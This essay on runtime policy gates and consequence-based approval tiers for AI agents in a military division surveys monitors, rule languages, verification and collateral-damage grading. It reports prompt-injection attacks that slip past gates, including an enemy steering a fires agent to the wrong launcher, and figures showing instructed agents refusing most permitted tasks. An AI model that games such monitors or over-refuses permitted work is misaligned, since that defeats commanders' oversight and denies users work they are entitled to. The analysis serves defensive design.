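Commander's intent often combines conditions a machine can check with questions that require judgment. If the order is to hold the river line until Thursday and keep the bridge standing, a gate can check the date and deny any munition whose damage radius reaches the bridge. Whether hitting a particular launcher helps to hold the line remains a judgment. Much of the work of preparing rules for a gate would probably be separating these two parts of each sentence, with a lawyer and an operations officer taking part.

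### What a gate can enforce by stopping an action

A rule can depend on clear facts and still be impossible for any gate to enforce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterized which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a running system, and introduced automata that specify exactly those policies. The monitor observes each step and can halt the system before the next one, but it cannot observe future steps or act on the system's behalf.

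As Basin et al. (2012) summarize the result, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. Roughly, the sequence of actions must be enough to tell whether the system has complied, and nothing bad may happen at any point along a compliant sequence. In symbols, let P be the set of compliant sequences and σ any sequence of actions:

if σ ∉ P, then σ has a finite beginning u such that uv ∉ P for every continuation v

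Every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can repair it, so the monitor has to stop the action that would complete the violation.

The legal review of strikes near a hospital makes a small example. Suppose each review covers one strike only. The automaton needs two states.

| Current state | Lawyer records approval | Lawyer withdraws approval | Agent requests a strike | Anything else |
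|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | Go to Reviewed | Stay | No move exists: stop | Stay |
| Reviewed | Stay | Go to Not reviewed | Allow, go to Not reviewed | Stay |

The automaton starts in "Not reviewed". Suppose the agent queries a database, the lawyer approves, and the agent requests a strike. The strike goes through and uses up the approval. If the agent then requests a second strike, the automaton has no transition for it, so the monitor blocks the request. The two requests may be identical, so the monitor could not distinguish them by checking each one alone. It also needs the automaton's current state, but no other history.

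A rule can also impose a duty, such as requiring the surveillance agent to warn the main force if the reconnaissance squadron reports contact with the enemy. Ten minutes of silence do not violate this rule, because the agent could still send the warning later. The same is true after any finite delay, so the rule is not a safety property and the monitor never reaches a point at which it should step in. Stopping the agent would not produce a warning anyway.

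Adding a deadline helps only partly. The rule "warn within five minutes" is violated at a definite moment, when five minutes pass without a warning. A gate can detect this and raise an alarm, but it has no action to block.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) handles duties in two ways. An open-ended duty stays pending during the session, and at the end the monitor reminds the agent of it and records a failure if the agent still does not comply. When the agent must perform a duty on its next action, the monitor rejects any other action. This puts pressure on the agent to comply, but an agent that does nothing still sends no warning. Blocking other actions could also be dangerous in a headquarters, where the surveillance agent might be unable to turn a camera toward the enemy because it had not yet filled in the warning correctly.

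A monitor that can insert its own actions can enforce some policies outside Schneider's class. For example, the division could let the gate itself send the warning whenever a contact report arrives. That seems sensible for a warning, since a false alarm does little harm. But a gate that inserted a strike would be another weapon system, with all the problems the gate was meant to solve.

Careful wording can also turn some duties into prohibitions. For example, a force must cancel an attack when it learns that the target is a hospital. A gate cannot enforce that duty directly, but it can enforce the safety property "fire no further round without a fresh check", although this does not stop a shell already in the air.

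Some secrecy rules fall outside the class for another reason. Suppose the agent's camera movements must not reveal which target the division will attack next. No single day's record can show a violation, because the rule depends on whether the cameras would have moved differently if the division had picked another target. A monitor records only the day that happened, but checking this rule requires comparing many possible days.

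### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known military design for such a monitor long predates agents built on language models. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, used U.S. Army funding to develop an "ethical governor" for armed robots, which he described in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. The governor sat between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposed actions, roughly where a policy gate sits. Arkin expressed the laws of war and the rules of engagement as prohibitions and obligations. The robot could fire only if the action broke no prohibition and at least one obligation called for it. The governor then searched for a weapon and a firing position that kept estimated civilian damage acceptable given the target's military importance. In one simulated scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the strike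 because of the location.

This design treated an obligation as one more condition for permission. The governor never had to make the robot fire, so this part of the design stayed within Schneider's limit.

Critics, including the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, objected that the governor could enforce a ban on attacking civilians only if the robot's sensors could tell a civilian from a fighter, which they could not do reliably. The critics also doubted that any algorithm could weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Both objections also apply to policy gates. Better sensors would weaken the first, but a technical advance seems unlikely to answer the second, because there is no agreed standard for weighing lives against military advantage.

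### Writing rules that an agent cannot talk its way around

Current methods mostly leave proportionality alone and try to make the other rules easier to write and harder to get wrong. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, defined a small language in which each rule has a trigger, some checks and a response. The legal review would look like this:

```
rule @legal_review
trigger   request_strike
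check     near_protected_site
          !legal_review_on_file
enforce   user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If every check is true, the software pauses and asks a person. It can also stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the model to reconsider, though the last option returns the decision to the component the rule was supposed to restrain. An officer could learn to read such a rule in a few minutes. The difficult part is `near_protected_site`, an ordinary program function that somebody still has to write.

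Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three civilian settings. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%), or 91% excluding two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the flaw being tested. The researchers let 58 of the flagged programs run after inspection showed they were harmless, so about one in six alarms was false. With a household robot agent, the rules prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. With driving software, the rules prevented violations in all eight test scenarios.

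Rules written by a model did less well. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote rules that caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented five of the eight driving violations. For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71%, but it also describes 95.6% as the share of hazards stopped, so the exact result is unclear. Given a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely, the model banned pouring altogether, which also stopped the robot from watering plants. Its rule for sensitive files listed the ones in its examples and missed similar ones. Newer models would surely do better, but they would still have to guess what a vague order meant. If a staff asked one to turn "avoid damage to cultural sites" into code, it might ban firing in the whole town or protect only the churches named in the order.

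ContrAgent, a 2026 system by Xiao and colleagues, extends this line of work with rules about whole sequences of actions. It compiles these rules into automata like the one for the legal review. Each rule has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For the division, the assumption might be that the no-strike database answers queries, and the guarantee that the agent requests no strike inside a listed boundary. After an incident, investigators could then see whether the agent broke a rule or the database was down.

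The most useful test compared this approach with simply telling the agent the rules. It used customer-service procedures in seven fields, including banking and healthcare, with 40 tasks in each. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure written into the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
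| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Compiled rules | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Putting the rules in the agent's instructions made it fairly safe but overcautious, increasingly so as the rules multiplied. When a task had ten or more constraints, the instructed agent completed only 18% of what it was allowed to do, while the agent with compiled rules completed at least 77%. With a weaker model, written instructions blocked just 45% of forbidden tasks, while compiled rules still blocked 98%. These figures are a good reason not to rely on pasting rules of engagement into an agent's instructions. Newer models may handle long lists of rules better. The benchmark also favors compiled rules because it supplies each procedure as an explicit set of constraints and thresholds, and rules of engagement are rarely written that way.

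In another test, Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which text planted in an email or web page tried to redirect an agent. The rules used no information about the attacks, yet they cut the success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks that got through involved no harmful tool call, so a gate had nothing to block. The others led the agent to make a harmful call with legitimate values. An enemy could probably get past the rules in the same way by persuading the fires agent to strike the wrong one of two listed launchers.

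### Proving the rule, or proving the action

A rule can compile without errors and still fail to do what its author meant. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, try to catch this before deployment. A model turns a written request into a policy function and a set of formal constraints. It asks the user about ambiguities and runs generated test cases. A separate program called a verifier then tries to prove a statement of this form:

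{C_pre} p {C_post}

If the conditions C_pre hold before the policy function p runs, C_post holds afterwards. For the legal review, C_pre could state that the coordinates are valid, and C_post could state that p never returns "permit" for a target within 500 meters of a protected site unless a review is on file. A proof covers all valid coordinates, including those a test would not try. If the proof fails, the verifier produces a counterexample and the model tries again. This slow work happens in advance, so at run time the software only runs the finished function.

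On a benchmark with ten agents and four types of attack, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero and raised task completion from 42.1% to 63.3%. Using a second model as a judge also stopped every attack, but task completion was 40.2%. The proofs may have contributed little to VeriGuard's result. When Miculicich and colleagues added its components one at a time, attacks fell to zero before they added the verification step, so the benchmark could not measure any further protection from the proofs.

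The results depended heavily on how the software responded to a violation. Ending the whole task stopped all attacks but also all useful work. Warning the agent without blocking anything let 11.9% of attacks succeed. The best combination blocked only the offending tool call and told the agent which policy it had broken. This is a reason for the division to use a gate that explains its denials to the fires agent.

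At run time, VeriGuard uses a language model to read the agent's text and fill in the policy's inputs, so even a provably correct function can still receive the wrong distance. The `request_strike` call avoids much of this problem because its fields are already structured. Miculicich and colleagues also warn that a model writes the formal constraints, so a person has to confirm that they express the original intent.

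*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies proof to individual actions rather than to rules. The agent must attach to every tool call a machine-checkable proof that the call keeps the agreed conditions, whatever the tool does within its described behavior. The agent does the hard work of finding the proof, and a small, trusted checker does the easy work of accepting or rejecting it. The conditions are mathematically guaranteed to hold for any agent, even a hostile one, as long as the tool descriptions are accurate. In the paper's example, a travel-booking agent with a budget of 2,000 euros may spend any amounts in any order, provided it proves that each booking keeps the total, including fees, within the limit. The division could set a daily limit on shells in the same way and leave the fires agent free to plan.

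A formula cannot settle whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular model with a particular prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. The system records the verdict, and the agent cannot get a better one by asking again. This works for hotels because both sides accept the risk of an odd rating. For proportionality, the same method would give a consistent, tamper-proof answer, but from a model that has no authority to decide. If the legal adviser were the appointed expert, the system would again be checking only that a person's judgment is on file.

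### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

Some requirements tolerate occasional lapses. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, separate hard constraints, which the agent may never break, from soft ones, which it may break if it recovers soon enough. Let C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) be the shares of hard and soft constraints that hold at step t. An agent satisfies the contract over a session of T steps with parameters p, δ and k if, given that the preconditions hold at the start:

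Pr[C_hard(t) = 1 at every step t] ≥ p

Pr[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps] ≥ p

Suppose the surveillance agent has to watch five sectors, with one soft constraint for each. With δ = 0.2, one unwatched sector is acceptable. If two are unwatched, C_soft falls to 0.6, and with k = 3 the agent has three steps to cover one of them again.

The probability applies to the whole session, which makes p harder to achieve. If an agent has an independent 99.9% chance of keeping its hard constraints on each action, it gets through 300 actions without a breach only about 74% of the time. Even p = 0.99 would allow a breach in one session out of a hundred, which is too many for a no-strike list. It makes more sense to enforce hard limits with a gate that blocks every violation it can detect, and to use probabilities for coverage, timeliness and other things that a gate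 cannot force.

Someone also has to measure p. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that distinguishing an agent with 95% reliability from one with 85% takes about 58 sessions if testing stops as soon as the evidence suffices, and 184 if the sample size is fixed. Their certificates do not apply to a different mix of missions, a new model version or another arrangement of agents, so a division that moved from defending a river to operating in a city would have to test its agents again.

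Using one agent to back up another raises the probability less than simple multiplication suggests. In civilian tests with 18,000 missions, two copies of the same small model both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. Using a different model as the backup reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different vendor did not reduce it significantly further. If the division used a second copy of the fires agent's model to check strike requests, the copy would probably miss many of the same errors.

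### Measuring meaning in place of writing rules

Writing explicit rules is slow, so it would help if software could check a proposed action directly against the text of an order. Language software can turn a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. In *Can Semantic Geometry Teach an AI Judgement?*, four studies published together in October 2026, Nguy tested whether the geometry of these vectors can support a decision before an agent acts. The distance between an action's vector and a policy's vector was supposed to show whether the policy was relevant, the angle between them whether the action complied, and their dot product, which also reflects the vectors' lengths, how grave the consequences would be.

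Algebra exposed one problem before any experiment. Software often scales all vectors to length 1. If c is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, the angular measure becomes 1 − c, the squared distance 2(1 − c) and the dot-product measure 1 − c. A weighted sum of the three, with weights α, β and γ, is then

α(1 − c) + 2β(1 − c) + γ(1 − c) = (α + 2β + γ)(1 − c)

The three measures, used individually or in any combination, rank actions exactly as the angle alone would. They can carry different information only if they include the lengths.

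The experiments used invented actions and policies from civilian-style tasks. A single compact score, with vector lengths added, did not reliably separate the ways an action can relate to a policy. Tested separately, distance was a workable sign of relevance and the angle gave some information about direction, but the dot product was a misleading measure of how serious the consequences were. Nguy's pipeline, which combined distance and angle, kept at least 96.8% of the applicable policies and cut the number to check by more than half, but its final decisions were correct only 45% to 59% of the time.

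The fourth study tested each stage separately. Simple word matching found all 2,880 instances of an applicable policy, including all 984 that should have blocked an action, and reduced the number of policies to check by a median of 97.7%. The complete system then sent all 2,304 test actions to a reviewer, so it never wrongly permitted one. Review was correct for 840 actions, but the system should have permitted 672 and denied 792. Giving it all the policies changed none of its decisions, so the problem was interpreting the policies rather than finding them.

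The word-matching result is largely due to the artificial test world, in which policies and actions shared key terms. Word matching would not connect "Do not fire on places of healing" with "strike launcher beside clinic", because they have no words in common. The evidence for the failure to interpret is also limited. Nguy tested two ways of producing vectors and one simple classifier that had to be at least 70% confident, and the study does not show which part caused the failure. It did not test the obvious alternative, a modern language model reading the order directly. Nguy now proposes a graph that links actors, authority, conditions, exceptions and consequences, but has not tested it. Nguy has a commercial interest in this area, including pending patents, but published a negative result, which makes it easier to believe.

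For now, geometry might help a staff find which of several hundred paragraphs are relevant to a strike request, but it has not been shown to determine whether the request complies.

### Who writes, changes and overrides the rules

Wang and colleagues observe that organizations accept different risks. A hospital may forbid an agent from adjusting medication, while a research laboratory allows it. In a coalition, several organizations influence the same strike. The defense ministry sets national legal limits, the division commander sets sectors and time windows, an ally may restrict what its own battery fires at, and a vendor writes much of the code.

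In the simplest arrangement, the gate permits an action only if every party's rules permit it. Each party can then add restrictions but cannot loosen another party's. A commander could narrow the area in which the fires agent may request strikes but could not remove a hospital from the national no-strike list.

Rules that are each reasonable can together cause deadlock. Suppose the ally insists that its liaison officer see the target imagery before its battery fires, while the ministry forbids sharing that imagery. The battery can then never fire. ContrAgent can search a library of rules for conflicts by checking whether all of them can hold at once, but that check would miss this deadlock, because an agent that never requests a strike breaks neither rule. To find it, the staff would have to check whether any request for that battery could ever pass, preferably before the battle.

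A vendor can influence the rules less visibly, by defining their terms. In the household robot test, the rule about pouring depended on a list of objects that were allowed to get wet, so whoever wrote the list decided what counted as safe. Likewise, someone has to decide whether `near_protected_site` covers a clinic in a tent or a school that fighters have occupied, and a contractor's programmer could do so without any officer noticing. The ministry should own such definitions, even if the vendor writes the code. ContrAgent translates each formal rule back into ordinary language, and a lawyer could review such a translation.

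Vendors may also restrict use through their terms of service, but as Ciliberto and colleagues stress, text cannot make an agent comply. A vendor can enforce a restriction technically only if it also controls something in the path of the action, such as the model's training or the code of the gate. A ministry would want to know about that control in advance, since it is in effect a rule that no officer wrote. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties verify the exact software that is running, so that it matters less who operates it. That could suit allies who do not want to rely on each other's administrators.

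Some rules also change more often than others. *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a 2026 proposal for business agents, recommends moving limits that change faster than the rest of a contract into an "operating envelope", a separate file with its own version number. The commander could then move a sector boundary every night without anyone changing the logic that the lawyers reviewed. The gate would need to verify that the change came from someone entitled to make it, which would require a record of who delegated what to whom. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a framework that combines run-time enforcement with cryptographic evidence of such delegation.

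Overrides are harder to get right. A rule that the fires officer can dismiss with a click is only advice, but if nobody can override it, an outdated entry for a hospital that moved away last month could stop the division from defending the bridge. A reasonable compromise would let each rule's owner name who may override it, for one request at a time and with a recorded reason. When the underlying data is wrong, correcting it is better than overriding the rule, because an override leaves the error in place for the next request. But the authority to change a no-strike list is usually held well above the division, so the correction may not come in time.

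## Matching the required authority to the consequence of an action

A supply sergeant can correct a fuel report without asking anyone, but a division usually cannot take a hospital off the no-strike list by itself, because a mistake there could do much more harm. Consequence tiers apply the same principle to agents. Each tier groups actions whose effects are similarly grave and similarly reversible, and all actions in a tier need the same level of authorization. The gate determines the tier of each proposed action, then checks whether a rule or a person with enough authority has authorized it.

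Oktenli's Modern War Institute article similarly recommends letting an agent take some actions on its own, such as collecting sensor data or repositioning, while requiring a person's explicit approval for others, such as a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay for the National Defense University, proposes mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds. Neither explains how to classify the many actions whose consequences fall between those of the examples above.

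### What a tier measures

An action can be grave for several reasons, which do not always occur together. One is severity, meaning how badly the action hurts the people it affects. Another is the number of people affected. A wrong order about rations may annoy ten thousand soldiers, while a wrong strike kills four people. The target also matters, because law and policy protect some places, such as hospitals, however few people are inside. So does the chance of escalation, which depends on how others respond. An unarmed drone that strays over a neutral country's border harms nobody and can fly back, but it may bring that country into the war.

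Reversibility is the easiest factor to get wrong. It is obvious in extreme cases, as a Council of the EU paper on collateral damage notes: "destroyed property can be rebuilt, people can't". *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in use, sorts an agent's actions into four classes. R0 actions have no external effect, software can reverse R1 actions automatically, R2 actions take effort or compensation to reverse, and R3 actions are irreversible.

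The class has to describe the effect of a command, which may be much harder to undo than the command itself. Turning the drone camera looks like R1 because the control software can turn it back, but nobody can recover a sighting it missed on the east road. The order to the reconnaissance squadron looks like R2 because the vehicles can return, but if the enemy attacks through the gap, the losses are permanent.

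In the invented division, the staff grade each action from 1 to 4 on all five properties, and the highest grade becomes the tier. If they averaged the grades instead, an action with one severe grade and four mild ones could end up in a low tier. A drawback of using the highest grade is that an action that is moderately bad in every respect gets the same tier as one that is moderately bad in only one.

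### Consequence, error and trust

A tier describes what an action can do, whether or not the agent has made a mistake. It does not account for how likely the agent is to be wrong or how much the staff trust it.

Suppose the surveillance agent picks the wrong direction for the camera half the time, and each mistake causes a loss of 20 points. The fires agent names the wrong target once in 1,000 requests, with a loss of 10,000 points each time. Both agents lose an average of 10 points per action, but they need different remedies. The surveillance agent needs better software. Better software would also help the fires agent, but any remaining error could kill people, so somebody with authority should see the request first.

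A good record is a tempting reason to lower a tier. After 300 correct strike requests, the fires officer may feel that approval has become a waste of time. If an agent makes no errors in n independent trials, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

According to Srivastava, 299 error-free trials show only that the error rate is below 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. A division will hardly ever submit that many requests for strikes near hospitals, and the requests would not be independent trials because the enemy adapts.

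In R-BED, an action's class depends on its inherent consequence, meaning the harm it could do without safeguards. A strong safeguard reduces the remaining risk but doesn't change the class. Without this rule, the division could lower an action's tier because an approval step exists, then use the lower tier to justify removing that step.

### How armed forces already grade decisions

The most detailed public example is the American method for estimating collateral damage, the unintended harm an attack does to civilians and their property. The newest edition with a public full text appears to be the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which later editions have replaced. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites an edition dated July 31, 2024, and teaches the same five levels,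 as do Canadian, French, Australian, Dutch and NATO schools. The overall structure therefore seems current, though details may have changed.

The analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target, and the process stops if nobody has. At Level 1, the analyst draws a circle around the target wide enough to contain the effects of nearly any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. If the circle contains no civilian or protected objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can end. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, with a narrower assumption about the weapon. Level 2 covers precision-guided munitions as a group, Level 3 covers a particular weapon, and Level 4 adds restrictions such as a fuze that delays the burst until the warhead is underground. At Level 5, the analyst estimates how many civilians would be killed or injured.

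Suppose the division wants to hit the rocket launcher 300 meters from the hospital, and its standard shell has a hazard radius of 400 meters (an invented figure). The hospital is within that radius, so the Level 3 estimate is "high". With a guided shell whose hazard radius is 200 meters, the estimate would be "low", so the method would support the attack with that shell only.

A final estimate of "high" is possible only at Level 5, when expected casualties exceed a cutoff in the rules of engagement. The target then counts as "sensitive", and the decision goes up to a special review unless orders have delegated it. The president or the secretary of defense sets the thresholds, but if they have not, a combatant commander may. A target can also be sensitive without high expected casualties, such as when the attacker cannot keep the weapon's effects on one side of a border. A building with several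 aimpoints normally takes the level of the worst one, much like the division's rule of taking the highest grade.

Consequence-based authorization grades the target, weapon and surroundings together, so two requests to strike the same launcher can need different approval. Choosing a smaller shell is a legitimate way to lower the required approval tier because it changes what the strike can do. Adding another approval should not lower the tier, because the shell is just as dangerous.

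The estimate leaves out passing cars, pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict, and secondary explosions. It also assumes that the target has been correctly identified, although a footnote in the 2015 edition says most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. Defense Daily raised the possibility that estimates may also be consistently too high or too low, which would put some strikes in the wrong tier. It also reported that the Pentagon maintains it does not need statistics on how well its estimation software performs in operations, so it is hard to tell how often strikes are put in the wrong tier.

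American doctrine dropped the numerical casualty cutoff in 2018, so the current test for "high" may differ from the one above. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that without a number, commanders are not forced to discuss what harm is acceptable. A number would also be easy to use in a gate, because software can compare a casualty estimate with a cutoff. But a cutoff may lead staff to treat every death below it as approved in advance.

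Air defense units use a simpler scheme called weapons control status. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defense or on a formal order. A commander can change the status for one area or one hour, which changes the authorization the same shot needs. A gate could use this status as one of its inputs.

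Commanders reserve some decisions for themselves or their superiors. In the extreme case, only the American president can order the use of nuclear weapons. People who handle the weapons follow a two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical components, and each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Neither has to outrank the other, because the rule relies on their independence. A second copy of the same AI model would not provide that independence. In tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two copies of a model mostly failed on the same missions.

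All of these practices developed around human decisions, and their public descriptions contain no tests with AI agents.

### Two reassignments that look alike

An action's tier should depend on its consequences. Assigning tiers by tool, with every database query in tier 1 and every unit reassignment in tier 2, would be easiest, but it would give the same tier to actions with very different consequences. In a scenario by Richard and colleagues, an agent proposes two reassignments. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit that screens the main effort one hour before the main effort goes into action, which leaves it exposed when it is most vulnerable. A standard test method would group both as unit reassignments and try one example from the group, so testers who picked the maintenance unit would learn nothing about the dangerous case.

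A gate that assigned tiers by tool would make the same mistake every day. It needs facts about the situation, such as what the unit is doing and for whom. The invented division might use this rule, in which the first line that fits decides:

```
RULE tier_of_reassignment
WHEN   reassign_unit
IF     the unit's current task is unknown                  THEN tier 4
IF     it protects a force due to move within 6 hours      THEN tier 4
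IF     it protects any other force                         THEN tier 3
ELSE                                                            tier 2
```

The squadron could be in tier 4 at dawn and tier 2 the next evening, when it is resting behind the river. The gate should take the unit's task from the current operations order, which the staff maintain, and ignore the agent's description of it. If the squadron took over the screen during the night and nobody updated the order, the gate would still assign the wrong tier.

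The rule also has gaps. A repair company protects nobody, so moving one is always in tier 2, even if it is the only company that can keep the bridge standing. The staff cannot close every gap in advance because they cannot list all the reassignments an agent might propose. Putting unknown cases in the highest tier helps only when the gate detects that a case is unknown.

With these rules, the five sample actions might fall out as follows. Higher tiers need more authority.

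| Action | What decides the tier | Tier | Who or what authorizes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | Nothing moves | 1 | A standing rule |
| Re-aiming the drone camera | A missed sighting on a quiet road | 2 | A standing rule; the intelligence officer can cancel |
| Moving the maintenance unit | Most of a day's repairs | 2 | The commander's standing order for repair and supply units; the operations officer can cancel |
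| Reassigning the screening unit | The main force may be attacked without warning | 4 | The operations officer and the division commander, in advance |
| Strike request near the hospital | Patients may die in a protected place | 4 | The fires officer and the legal adviser, in advance; higher headquarters if the damage estimate is high |

On a day when the main force is not moving, the squadron's reassignment would fall in tier 3, which requires only one officer's advance approval. The query is in tier 1 only because of its direct effect, and classifying it on that basis is a weakness.

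### When approval is worth its cost

Approval takes time and attention, so a staff needs a way to decide where the middle tiers begin. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error, L the loss if the wrong action runs, and C the loss from the review itself, which is mostly delay. L and C must use the same unit.

Without approval, the average loss per action is pL. With approval, the errors the reviewer misses still cost p(1 − d)L, and every action also bears the cost C. Approval is worth having when

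p(1 − d)L + C < pL

which simplifies to

p × d × L > C

Suppose p = 0.01, d = 0.6 and C = 2. If a mistake would cause a loss of 1,000, approval prevents an average loss of 6, which is more than C, so the staff should require it. If a mistake would cause a loss of 50, approval prevents an average loss of only 0.3, so the action should run without it. The break-even loss is 2 ÷ 0.006, or about 333.

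The result depends heavily on the reviewer. If d falls to 0.1, approval reduces the expected loss by only 1 for the action with a loss of 1,000, so requiring it is no longer worthwhile. That does not make the action safe to run without review, which would still cause an average loss of 10. If success is worth less than that to the division, the gate should deny the action until somebody improves the agent or the review.

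Reviewers also refuse good requests. Suppose the officer wrongly rejects 5% of them, and each is worth 100 points. The average loss from each review then rises by almost 5 points to nearly 7, so requiring an approval that saves 6 points is no longer worthwhile.

The timing of the review also affects d. If the gate holds an action until an officer answers, the officer only has to notice the error and refuse. For an action already under way, Srivastava multiplies the chance of detecting a failure by the chance of intervening in time and the chance that the intervention contains the harm. Values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 give 0.576. If the intervention always comes too late, the result is zero, even if the officer detects every failure. This is a reason to require advance approval for reassigning the squadron if its absence could do harm before anyone noticed.

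Nobody in a real headquarters will know p or L precisely, so the inequality is most useful for finding actions that are far from the threshold and for identifying which number the staff disagree about.

### Why legal duties come first

The inequality applies only where the law and the rules of engagement leave a choice. If the legal adviser must review strikes near hospitals, the division cannot skip the review even if the saving is 1.9 and the cost is 2.

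The calculation works with averages, but a legal duty applies to each attack, so an attack that a commander expects to cause excessive civilian harm is unlawful even if the same policy would save lives over a thousand attacks. The calculation also needs a common unit. For the strike request, someone would have to decide how many minutes of a gun crew's time equal a patient's life. The division would make that decision, although it would bear only the delay and the patients would bear the loss.

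Srivastava rejects this kind of trade even for business systems. R-BED does not put prices on non-monetary harms in order to add them to financial ones. No benefit can offset a categorical prohibition, and a small expected loss does not make a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable.

Only people have authority, so someone entitled to decide on the attack must approve it, even if that person would never find a mistake in the agent's work. The gate should therefore require approval whenever a law, an order or a rule of engagement demands it, and use the inequality only for other actions.

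### What R-BED's tier rules add

R-BED's own tiers instead set how closely an organization should monitor each way a system could cause harm. They rest on five judgments: how grave the consequence is (1 to 4), how broad the exposure is (1 to 4), how well the safeguards have performed in tests, whether the evidence is current, and whether monitoring would detect trouble before harm occurs. The first rule that fits determines the tier. T1 is the strictest tier, so the numbering runs opposite to the division's.

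| Rule | Condition | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| TR1 | Consequence 3 or 4, with inadequately tested safeguards, stale or unresolved evidence, or detection that may be too slow | T1 |
| TR2 | Consequence 4 or irreversible harm, with verified safeguards, current evidence and fast detection | T2, never lower |
| TR3 | Consequence 3, with verified safeguards and current evidence | T2 |
| TR4 | Consequence 2, broad exposure, and weak safeguards or evidence | T2 |
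| TR5 | Any other case of consequence 2, or consequence 1 with broad exposure and weak safeguards | T3 |
| TR6 | Everything else | T4 |

TR1 applies if nobody has tested the legal review of strikes near hospitals. The suggested defaults for T1 are a daily check of warning signals, a weekly human review, a monthly retest of the safeguards and a new authorization at least every 90 days. Once independent testers have verified the safeguards, monitoring can relax to T2 but no further. For T4, a monthly check and an annual review are enough.

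Read literally, the rules can treat a harm more loosely when the safeguards against it are weaker. An irreversible harm of consequence 2 with narrow exposure, such as a lost sighting of moderate importance, gets T2 under TR2 if the safeguards are verified. If they are weak, the harm fails TR2 and falls under TR5, which gives the looser T3. Treating every irreversible harm as at least consequence 3 would fix this.

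The form of the rules carries over to single actions, but the schedules do not, since a gate has to answer in milliseconds and cannot wait for a monthly retest. The rules are ordered from worst to mildest, use no numerical weights, treat unknown detection speed as bad, and report which rule applied so that people can challenge it. The division's rule for reassignments already works in much the same way.

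R-BED also lets an organization credit human oversight as a safeguard only after testing it with seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong requests mixed into a realistic workload. The organization must measure both how many bad requests the reviewers stop and how many good ones they reject. If reviewers cannot block or reverse the action, the claim of oversight fails outright. For high-consequence actions, a team's measurement of its own reviewers does not count.

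The result must also hold at the lower end of the 95% range for d. If the division's officers stop 36 of 60 seeded errors, the measured d is 0.6, but the lower end is about 0.47. Using 0.47 raises the break-even loss in the earlier example from 333 to about 430. Until it has measured d, the division would have to assume that d is zero. It should still ask for approval where the law requires it, but it could not cite that approval as a reason to give the agent more freedom.

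Srivastava, an independent researcher, demonstrates the framework on an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds, and acknowledges that nobody has validated it empirically. The framework is useful here as a clear set of proposals that a military could test.

### A harmless report that starts a strike

Suppose the surveillance agent writes one line to the shared database, giving a position and the label "hostile rocket launcher". The entry belongs in tier 1 if judged by its direct effect, because it doesn't move anything. The fires agent then reads the entry and prepares a strike request.

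Grading every report by its worst possible consequence would put nearly all of them in tier 4, since almost any sighting might contribute to a strike. If reports are graded only by their direct effect, the check on the strike request becomes the only safeguard. That check may not help, because two officers can approve a properly made request to strike a misidentified vehicle. The footnote about misidentification suggests that most of the damage begins with this kind of error.

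A better solution is to split the tool call. Of 400 entries in a day, perhaps 390 record weather, road conditions and vehicles of no interest. The other ten label something as hostile or change the position of a target. The division could leave the 390 in tier 1 and have an intelligence officer confirm the ten before the fires agent can read them. This works as long as the staff know which fields lead to strikes, and they may not when agents read each other's free text.

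### When doing nothing costs lives

Holding a request at a gate has consequences too, although the gate's design assumes that waiting is safe. If the launcher is firing at the bridge, each minute of delay may kill soldiers. In the inequality, this delay raises C. If C is 50 instead of 2, requiring approval is worthwhile only when the harm from a mistake would exceed about 8,300.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, collateral damage estimation does not limit a commander's right of self-defense and should not be the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target. Oktenli is stricter and wants a high-stakes action to wait for a limited time, then abort if authorization has not come. For a missile defense battery, however, aborting would let the incoming missile land.

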